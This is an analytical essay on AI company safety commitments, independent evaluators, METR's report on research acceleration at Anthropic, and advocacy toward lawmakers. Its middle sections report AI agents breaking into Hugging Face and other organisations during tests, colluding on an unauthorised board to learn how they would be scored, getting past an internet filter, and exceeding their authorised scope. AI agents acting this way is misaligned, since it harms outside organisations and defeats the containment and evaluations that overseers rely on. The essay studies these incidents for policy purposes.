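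These policies can lead to expensive decisions. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in its framework. The company said that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests, so OpenAI gave up some sales.

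Anthropic's original policy also committed it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that one company stopping alone would only change who was ahead.

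This argument is about competition and would hold even if the danger were as great as Anthropic thought in 2023. In the race game, a company that fears losing ground more than it fears the danger makes the same choice. Defenders of the change can say that a promise to stop while rivals continued was never credible, and that officials are better off knowing a company's real intentions. Critics can answer that the old pledge was useful because it did not depend on rivals. A conditional pledge could still end the race if every leading company made it and could check on the others, but without a way to check, each could wait indefinitely for the rest.

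Version 3.0 relies more on published risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are acceptably safe. METR has reviewed several of them. For an October 2025 pilot report on sabotage by Claude models, Anthropic showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts. In May 2026, after Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially at an earlier stage.

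SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how companies manage AI risks, has tried to measure how much more they could do. In its ratings as of mid-2026, Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 35%. A company that adopted every best practice already in use at any rated company would have scored 59%, so Anthropic could have gained 24 points without anyone inventing a new safety measure. The ratings depend on what SaferAI chooses to count, and the same practice may cost some companies much more than others. Still, the ratings suggest that companies often leave a measure unused even after a competitor has shown that it works in practice.

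Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, has come to a similar view. He now thinks about 40 known measures, none especially hard, would remove much of the risk from misaligned AI. But he has become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies will have the time or desire to carry out.

### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

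METR and Redwood published their own reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI had by then paused some of its training. On 18 August, it announced that it had stopped the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The pause came before the reports were published, so their publication cannot have caused it, although the investigators may have shared findings with OpenAI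 earlier.

OpenAI had several reasons to pause training in August after the attack. The attack was direct evidence that the company could not contain its own agents. Hugging Face could also claim damages, and the public knew about the break-in. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, which cannot explain the August pause unless OpenAI expected it. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had begun looking into AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Comparing the attack with a similar failure that stayed within OpenAI's own computers would help separate these reasons. If OpenAI also paused training after a failure that harmed nobody and that no outsider knew about, the evidence would be the more likely cause.

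On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. If Anthropic found the break-ins only by checking its records after the Hugging Face attack, another company's accident had supplied the evidence. If it had known since the spring, public attention seems the likelier reason for the timing.

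Both companies thus paused some work without waiting for rivals to promise the same, a few months after Anthropic had said it would slow down only if others did. But the pauses lasted weeks and covered particular kinds of training, so they were much smaller than the halt described in Anthropic's old pledge. Developers also bear more of this harm than of most others, because a developer whose agents break into other companies faces claims and lost customers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist John Strand called AI models going rogue "an actual business risk".

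OpenAI paused again in September, and accounts of the reason differ. The company's report attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, and said the pause came hours after the company disclosed them. If that account is right, the prospect of angry officials may have mattered more than the technical failure. Internal messages showing when managers decided to pause would help settle the question.

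OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that test results matter. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders had no access to those results, and the company could have released the model without disclosing them. But OpenAI made the decision during two federal inquiries. The US government had also delayed the general release of an earlier OpenAI model, so the company had reason to expect trouble if the new one misbehaved. A similar decision made without this government pressure would be stronger evidence that test results alone can change a company's plans.

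### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He also promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and named METR as a suitable one. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match that promise. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

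On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work, citing both the accord and the company's own earlier commitment. Amodei made that commitment 17 days before the signing, so the accord cannot have prompted it, but it may make the commitment harder to abandon. The accord would probably deserve some credit if a company that had made no earlier promise hired a demanding auditor after signing and gave that auditor the right to publish.

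Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three access levels.

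| Level | What the evaluator sees | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second level |

At the two higher levels, evaluators can publicly dispute a redaction as long as they don't reveal the redacted content. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or its practices. METR may have had some bargaining power because Amodei had praised it by name, and a public refusal would have embarrassed him. METR also published its own conditions in the week of the announcement, including private interviews with staff and timely publication. Reuters had revealed the dispute over publication a few days before Anthropic announced its terms, so press pressure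 may have helped too. Drafts of the agreement from before and after the Reuters story would show whether that pressure made a difference.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted by Global Security Mag, welcomed the access but thought the comparison weakened the company's case. Large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while six people at a frontier developer will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic and OpenAI also select their evaluators, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner.

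OpenAI had not yet acted on its promise when UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* described the new arrangement in October. A company that matches a rival's pledge on the same day is probably thinking about the rival's reputation as well as the evidence. How much OpenAI lets its evaluators publish will show its motives more clearly.

### METR's November report and its redactions

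METR published a much deeper study of Anthropic on 5 November, looking at how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It had begun this work before the embedding arrangement, under different terms. AI systems could help build better AI systems, which would then help even more. This process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could make AI progress too fast for safety work to keep up.

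Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training, internal surveys and around 15 interviews with key staff. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it got more data.

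The estimate applies to tasks with clear definitions and gradable results, and it is sensitive to METR's assumptions. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) notes that the figure from benchmark scores ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumes task difficulty is distributed. He adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what Anthropic had removed. It said the public would have to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development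 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded in reply that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risk worse.

McCandlish's argument has some merit, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research might well help a competitor. But his safety and commercial reasons would justify the same redactions. We could tell the two apart by looking at evidence that would embarrass Anthropic without helping a competitor, or by letting someone with no stake in the AI race read the full text. Zvi, who would have liked fewer redactions, wants Congress to subpoena it.

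Anthropic's public August risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version said the speedup plausibly exceeded that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that by her reading the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

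Anthropic allowed METR to publish these criticisms shortly before what could be the largest stock market flotation ever. A firm concerned only with its image might not have taken that risk, though investors might be glad to hear that a company's research is moving twice as fast. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised new safety and security measures, as well as a further report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy. He did not announce a slowdown, although Amodei had called for one across the industry in September. If Anthropic now accepts a restriction that costs it money and that its rivals do not share, that would suggest METR's evidence influenced the decision, because concern for reputation alone would be unlikely to explain it.

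### Safety staff and the charge of safetywashing

People who join AI companies to make them safer can point to much of this record to support their choice. Employees see models months before the public does, know which tests are easy to pass, and can suggest a fix while it is still easy to make. Outside reviewers depend on them too. METR worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew the most at the company about measuring the acceleration. If everyone who worried about the danger had refused to work there, METR would have had fewer useful people to ask and might not have been invited at all.

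Critics reply that employing safety staff helps protect the company from criticism. The company decides which of their findings to publish, and their salaries and shares grow with the business. On this view, a company gets much of the political benefit of caring about safety by funding a research team. Some critics draw a comparison with virology, where people worried about engineered viruses do not usually found companies to handle the viruses more carefully than competitors would.

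Defenders answer that companies would keep building without these employees, probably with worse safeguards. That is a good answer to the claim that safety staff achieve nothing, but it doesn't address the possibility that they improve safeguards a little while also making a strong law less likely. The more likely someone thinks it is that outside pressure could stop or slow the companies, the more heavily they will weigh this second effect.

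Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood has roughly estimated the chance of an AI takeover in different scenarios. He puts it at about 45% in a scenario close to the present, where about ten people inside each company try to get safety measures adopted, and at about 7% with a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown. He has since estimated a smaller difference, and nobody can test such figures. But these estimates show how someone can value the people inside companies and still think they are nowhere near enough.

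The criticism that this work gives companies cover is strongest when a voluntary measure replaces a binding one. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and the accord lets them name an auditor without giving any official the power to act on the auditor's findings. The criticism is weaker when insiders produce evidence that outsiders can use even if the company objects. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, which a congressional committee could subpoena.

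## Briefing lawmakers and ministers

A congressional committee would subpoena METR's full report only if its members knew about it and wanted to read it. Lawmakers and ministers deal with dozens of subjects at once, so somebody usually has to bring them the evidence on AI and explain why it matters. Advocates do this through briefings, such as a half-hour meeting in a legislator's office or a short memo to a minister's adviser.

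For a briefing to influence a law, the official has to read or listen to it, believe the person giving it, decide to spend time on the subject, and then persuade her colleagues. Researchers know much more about the early steps than about the last one.

### Free labour for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as a subsidy of free expert labour to allies, rather than as an attempt to change minds. A legislator who wants to influence policy has to draft amendments, negotiate and recruit colleagues, and she cares about more subjects than her office has time for. A lobbyist who specialises in one subject can give her research, draft text and news of how other members will vote, which lets her do more of what she already wanted to do.

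Suppose a senator's office works 100 hours a week and spends 10 of them on AI. An advocacy group saves the office 20 hours by writing material its staff would otherwise have written. If the office divides the saved time as it divides the rest, only 2 of those 20 hours go to AI. An office that already spends half its time on AI would put 10 of them into it, so the group does better by helping that office.

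Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works more like a matching grant, because the legislator has to contribute effort too. If an advocacy group adds an hour of work for every hour her office spends on AI, 10 hours of her office's work become 20. She may also move staff from other subjects, since an hour on AI now achieves twice as much. But a legislator who spends no time on AI gains nothing from the offer, and no group wants to give extra staff time to an opponent.

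On this account, groups without votes or money to offer can still get meetings because they save an office work. A small AI safety organisation therefore doesn't need leverage to be useful to a sympathetic senator. Its help will have the most effect with a committee chair or party leader, who can achieve more with the same effort. Companies can give the same kind of help to their own allies, though, and they can usually afford more of it.

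Lobbyists sometimes try to change a legislator's mind. Hall and Deardorff expect this mainly when her views are weak, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt, and they think these conditions seldom occur together. AI may be unusual because many legislators haven't yet formed a view on it. But most AI bills never reach a close public vote, so advocates will often do better to help a few committed members, who can then try to persuade their colleagues.

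Public pressure affects even legislators whose votes it cannot change. If constituents start writing to their representatives about an issue, Hall and Deardorff expect a strong supporter to work harder on it and a strong opponent to become less active. Only members near the middle are likely to switch sides.

### Getting a legislator's attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether expertise gets legislators interested in AI policy. With an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral facts and a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think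 tank and linked to its website. Each email also presented AI as either an ethical issue or a matter of technological competition.

The researchers measured engagement by whether someone clicked on the links, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators that December. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had responded, expert information would have raised the number to about 13.

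Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, and so did those in states with little experience of AI policy. This is a problem for advocates, because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the most help. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that the emails about ethics did as well as those about economics with both parties.

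A click shows that a message got someone's attention, but that person may have been an aide, or an opponent who wanted to know what the other side was planning. The experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, remembered the facts a month later or voted differently. Attention can even come with lower support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. The Schiffs' emails also did not warn about extinction or loss of control, so we can't learn from their results how legislators respond to such warnings.

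### Changing a legislator's position

Other experiments come closer to measuring persuasion. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, gave state legislators research on randomly chosen bills and counted how many bills they then cosponsored. The research increased cosponsorship by 60% over the usual rate. Support fell for bills when the research was critical of them, so the legislators were responding to what they read, not just returning a favour. In a related study, which Zelizer discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the effect spread to legislators who shared an office with those he had briefed.

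In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) examined whether it matters who briefs legislators. For 16 bills on veterans' affairs in a southern US state, a disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues briefed some legislators in person, and a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to others.

| Who gave the briefing | Bills supported | Difference from control after adjustment | Standard error |
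|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control) | 16.3% | – | – |
| Citizen advocate | 13.5% | −1.2 points | 2.1 |
| Legislative staffer | 26.7% | +4.0 points | 3.1 |

The staffer's lead shrinks after adjustment because two popular bills happened to come up unusually often in his briefings. With a standard error of 3.1, his true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to +10 points. This comparison is too imprecise to establish Camp and his co-authors' conclusion that legislators trust neutral staff more than advocates, though the conclusion is plausible and Zelizer's earlier experiment used the same staffer.

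In three further experiments, a college lobbyist and the head of a trade association sent research to about 200 legislators in a northern state and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. None of the experiments showed a detectable effect. In the first, 1.4% of the legislators who got the research tweeted, compared with 2.9% of those who got only the request.

All four experiments began after the main text of the bills was settled. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that an adviser who helps write a bill may have much more influence than one who recommends it later. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* gives another reason to brief early. Legislators' beliefs about what proposals would cost were inaccurate and biased, and expert research improved those beliefs. By the time they voted, however, legislators seemed to have fairly accurate beliefs.

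### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants laws against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff meet as many legislators as they can, from any party, usually in pairs, and speak openly about the risk of human extinction. They also ask legislators to support the campaign publicly. Each new name may make it easier for the next legislator to sign, and a long list gives ministers a reason to respond. The briefings provide technical input, while the signatures and the more than 195,000 messages that ControlAI has helped citizens send to elected officials add political pressure.

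*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes the first months of this work in the UK, from late 2024 to mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the lawmakers she briefed were MPs, or roughly 25 of the 650 in the House of Commons. A similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that she had since doubled the number of meetings.

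According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, the organisation briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year, and more than 110 UK lawmakers joined a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. These figures do not show what share of the briefed lawmakers joined, because lawmakers could join without a briefing and some of the 200 may sit in parliaments outside the UK. Lawmakers who were already worried about AI were probably also more willing to meet, so even the true share would overstate what the briefings achieved.

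ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament. Samuel Buteau, its only campaigner in Canada, had formed a cross-party group of MPs who signed the campaign's statement. He testified at the hearings, as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

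Debates and hearings do not bind developers. ControlAI says it now wants to speed up its progress "from awareness to policy action", which suggests that it also sees binding law as still to be achieved.

### CeSIA's private advice

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) works mostly with a few officials in the executive branch. Co-founder Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie says that about 70% of its work consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker.

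An adviser starts by finding out what an official is working on that month. He sends a short note on that topic, even if it has little to do with catastrophic risk, and perhaps introduces the official to somebody useful. After a few exchanges, the official may call with a question closer to CeSIA's concerns, and is then more likely to take a warning seriously. Ségerie used to deliver the whole warning at the first meeting, an approach he calls the bazooka. He found that it could ruin the relationship, which is a serious loss when only three or four officials matter and they all know one another.

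CeSIA obtains small, specific changes this way. The OECD collects answers from AI companies under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme set up by the G7. Ségerie says CeSIA made sure the questions covered whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. Companies can still give poor answers, but they can no longer claim that they weren't asked about these topics.

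### Why the constitution matters

ControlAI's method suits the UK because British prime ministers depend on the support of MPs. Backbenchers can embarrass ministers or rebel against them, and a backbencher briefed this year may be a minister next year. Canada has a similar system, so the same method could work there.

French voters elect their president directly, and the president appoints a prime minister who need not be a member of parliament. The main AI law that applies in France is the EU's AI Act, which the French parliament did not write. Ségerie therefore thinks that CeSIA gains more from two or three people in the French executive than it would from briefing the whole parliament. If he had three times as many staff, he would still assign a third of them to work with legislators. The National Assembly can bring down a government, so the difference between the two countries is one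 of degree. International bodies have no parliament that could force them to act, so private advice is the more natural method there.

Advocates who work through the executive can lose their gains at an election, as they did when President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes early AI policy in the United States as having appeared bipartisan. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, thinks advocates made a mistake by supporting an order that only one party had endorsed. He would have wanted some Republicans on record first. Others thought Congress would not act soon and an order was the best they could get in the time available.

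### Who deserves the credit

Outsiders find it hard to judge the effect of private advice. One critic who works in the same French circles as CeSIA doubted that CeSIA's actions had led to the successes Ségerie partly credited to it. Ségerie replied that CeSIA had been absent from most of the meetings behind the wider successes he had listed, and that he had meant only to show that such work exists. He also accepts that public pressure may have created the opening that private advisers used. He claims a few results for CeSIA itself that people can check now or will soon be able to, such as its changes to the Hiroshima questions and a section of a UNESCO draft on "red lines", or things AI should never do.

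The same critic's deeper concern was that outsiders can't correct a bad private briefing because they never hear it, whereas somebody usually points out a foolish claim in a public campaign. An incompetent adviser could spoil relations with the few officials who matter, and other groups would never learn why those officials had stopped answering. The critic wanted advisers to keep briefing officials privately but to give them their actual reasoning, so that trust would depend more on being clear and right than on being politically useful.

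ControlAI's signatures are public, but they don't prove that its briefings caused the debates and hearings. To find out more, it could list legislators, invite a randomly chosen half first and compare the two halves six months later, much as Zelizer did. CeSIA can't run such a test with only three officials, but it could date its memos and later publish them beside the official text to show whether its wording came first.

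### Ségerie's case for more advocacy

In 2026 Ségerie argued that AI safety now lacks political will more than it lacks research. He starts from the unused safety measures that SaferAI and Shlegeris had pointed to, and argues that governments will have to enforce them because competition keeps companies from adopting them. Even cheap and familiar measures can take years to be adopted. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to obtain the ingredients of a dangerous virus, but no law requires the screening.

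Ségerie says governments will not act until perhaps 100 to 1,000 influential people see the danger, and that most of these people have never had a serious conversation about it. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums have never had one. In the US Congress, 40 members, about 7% of the total, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but he counts only about three who have gone much further, for instance by introducing bills. He also searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance and found that fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risk. A reader then pointed out that about 7% raised some form of loss of control, and Ségerie added the correction.

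Green-Lowe's 2025 estimate of staffing in US AI governance supports the same conclusion. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Ségerie would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. If the total stayed the same, about 73 full-time researchers would have to move to advocacy to reach equal numbers, and about 138 to reach three advocates per researcher.

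Green-Lowe ran an advocacy group and Ségerie runs one now, so both have an interest in this conclusion, as Ségerie acknowledges. The count is also one person's estimate, and it covers policy researchers but not the engineers who study AI models. It doesn't measure what one more advocate would achieve. A researcher who finds a cheaper safeguard, or writes a definition that holds up in court, may do more for a bill than another round of meetings. Still, the ratio is hard to defend if the main obstacle is that officials haven't heard the warning. In Brussels, advocates also compete for officials' time with an industry that gets most of the senior European Commission meetings on AI.

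Ségerie thinks half an hour with a busy minister's adviser achieves almost nothing by itself. He infers this from a study of doorstep canvassing in which a ten-minute conversation changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He also infers that officials need to hear the same warning several times from independent people, so he wants donors to stop rejecting a group just because another already covers the same institution. Zelizer found a much larger effect, but on bills about which most legislators probably had no firm view, so the result doesn't show that one meeting could persuade a minister to slow down an industry.

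To show how much political will might matter, Ségerie uses Greenblatt's estimates of AI takeover risk, which were originally 45% on the present course and 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt then took part in the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. He now estimates the risk under such an agreement at about 19%, so the relative reduction in risk has fallen from 84% to 58%.

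These personal estimates compare two finished outcomes but don't include the probability that advocates will bring about the better one. If a briefing campaign raised the chance of such an agreement by one percentage point, takeover risk would fall by about a quarter of a point under the revised figures. That reduction could still be very valuable, but it is much smaller than a reader might expect from the headline numbers.

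### Objections to the case

The policy writer Dean Ball argues that officials who act on a warning too early may pass the wrong law and find it hard to repeal. He also doubts that the US government would use new powers well. Laufer's model gives one example of how a law could be wrong, in which a weak rule leaves a product less safe than no rule would. Ségerie answers that the disagreement is mostly about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover near 50% will accept a clumsy law, while someone who thinks it very unlikely will want better evidence first. Ball could accept every fact in a briefing and still disagree with the person giving it, so more briefings alone won't resolve the disagreement.

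Another researcher, Richard Ngo, worries that raising the alarm without a concrete proposal can make things worse. People who become convinced that AI is powerful may decide to build it first, and he cites the founding of OpenAI as an example. Ségerie partly agrees, and thinks advocates should bring specific requests. They now have some, such as enforcing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An official who receives a specific request knows how to act on the warning, though she may still conclude that the right response is to build AI first.

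Events may alert officials to AI dangers faster than advocates can, but on Ségerie's account, officials learn little about a danger from an event if nobody has explained to them beforehand what to look for. He concedes that officials may have learned more about cyberattacks from Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that drew governments' attention to AI hacking in 2026, than from all the civil society groups combined. Yet in his meetings with ministers' staff, most considered hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control. Some asked whether it was only hype, and he says he had to tell them that Anthropic was good at marketing but that the underlying trend was real.

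Congress's reaction to the Hugging Face attack partly supports him. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes Senator Hawley's letter asking OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, as well as Senator Bernie Sanders's plans for a bipartisan briefing and a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Both senators were concerned about AI before the attack. Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict this, since members who already cared had the most use for the new evidence. If members with no earlier interest in AI had led the response, the attack would look more like a substitute for advocacy.

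Lawmakers can also fear AI without sharing the advocates' main concern. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a congressional discussion in April at which one member worried about chatbots handling government data and another about fake pornography. A third feared that an AI system might stop the US military from using lethal force because the system judged it immoral. An advocate worried about loss of control would want to brief the third member soon, because his solution might be to train military systems never to refuse an order.

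Political will may also grow without much help. By the count Ségerie uses, the number of members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control was doubling about every five and a half months. If that continued, all 535 would have done so within about 21 months, though early growth of this kind usually slows. Ségerie doubts it will happen soon enough. A member who has mentioned the subject once in public may still not be ready to vote for a costly law.

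### What advisers leave out to keep their access

Officials invite CeSIA to private meetings partly because they see it as a serious organisation rather than a campaign. Ségerie admits that it could lose some of those invitations if it advocated openly. He thinks different groups should take different roles, with some advising quietly while others speak bluntly. But quiet advisers also have a reason to leave out whatever their hosts would find strange, especially the possibility of human extinction.

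Ségerie describes a joint submission that about ten civil society organisations prepared for an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call he started for red lines on AI. Their final text referred to "unacceptable risks" but named none, not even cyberattacks. The drafters wanted the submission to gain them access to officials, and feared that officials who disagreed with one named risk would dismiss the whole document. CeSIA spent two weeks trying to get the risks included, then declined to sign and submitted its own version. Ségerie calls the drafters thoughtful people who made a defensible bet. He also admits that CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake.

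An official who reads such a submission may wrongly conclude that the group behind it doesn't fear a catastrophe, since she would expect a group that did to mention it. If ten groups all leave it out, it will look to her as if ten experts are not especially worried. The next adviser who does raise the subject will then seem like an extremist, even if all ten privately agree with him. This can happen without any group lying, and each may have made a reasonable decision about its own meeting.

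Omitting a concern does less harm when the request is justified without it. For example, an official can support incident reporting because of fraud or hacking, so an adviser who wants it because of extinction risk need not start there. Advisers can also invite an outside researcher to describe the risk bluntly. AI Safety Connect, a group that holds events alongside international AI summits, has had policymakers listen to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%, and Ségerie says some of them left shaken.

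An adviser eventually has to explain the real reason for a rule, because officials may have to defend it. Ségerie warns that a measure adopted without its rationale will not last once it becomes inconvenient. Suppose a minister agrees to incident reporting because of fraud, and a company then asks her to exempt models it uses only internally. If she knows only about the danger of fraud against the public, she has little reason to refuse. But internal models are among those that raise the most concern about loss of control, so she could give up the part of the rule her adviser cared about most.

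## Writing codes, standards and tests for regulators

Laws on AI usually leave the most technical questions open. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly dangers large enough to affect the whole EU market. It does not specify which tests they must run or how often. Few officials know enough to fill these gaps without help.

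Expertise probably has its most direct effect when codes, standards and tests are being written. Legislators have already decided that companies must act, so an expert who defines what counts as an adequate test changes what companies have to do, even if the companies think the test isn't worth the money. But developers have experts too, and usually more of them.

### Who wrote the EU code

The AI Act provided for a code of practice to turn its general duties into practical steps. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a research briefing for the European Parliament, describes the code as non-binding. The duties are binding, though, and a developer that doesn't follow the code has to show that it meets them in some other way.

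The European Commission put 13 independent experts in charge of the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who has warned about losing control of AI. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on assessing, reducing and managing the risks of the most capable models. Nearly 1,400 people took part in the first round.

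Developers had much better access than other participants, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Developers attended their own workshops with the chairs. Everyone else submitted questions in advance, voted on which ones the chairs should answer, and could not speak or write comments during the meetings. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third of four drafts. Google nonetheless complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the developers.

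The investigation came from two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, and it relied partly on anonymous sources. The groups also obtained confidential lobby papers, which makes some of their claims easier to check. But Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told them the process could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all. The drafters also had good reason to consult developers closely, since developers know best which tests are practical.

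*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who supported the drafting. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while it was working for the Commission. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The consultants organised meetings and summarised comments rather than writing the rules, but summarising hundreds of comments can affect which ones the drafters notice.

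### How the drafts changed

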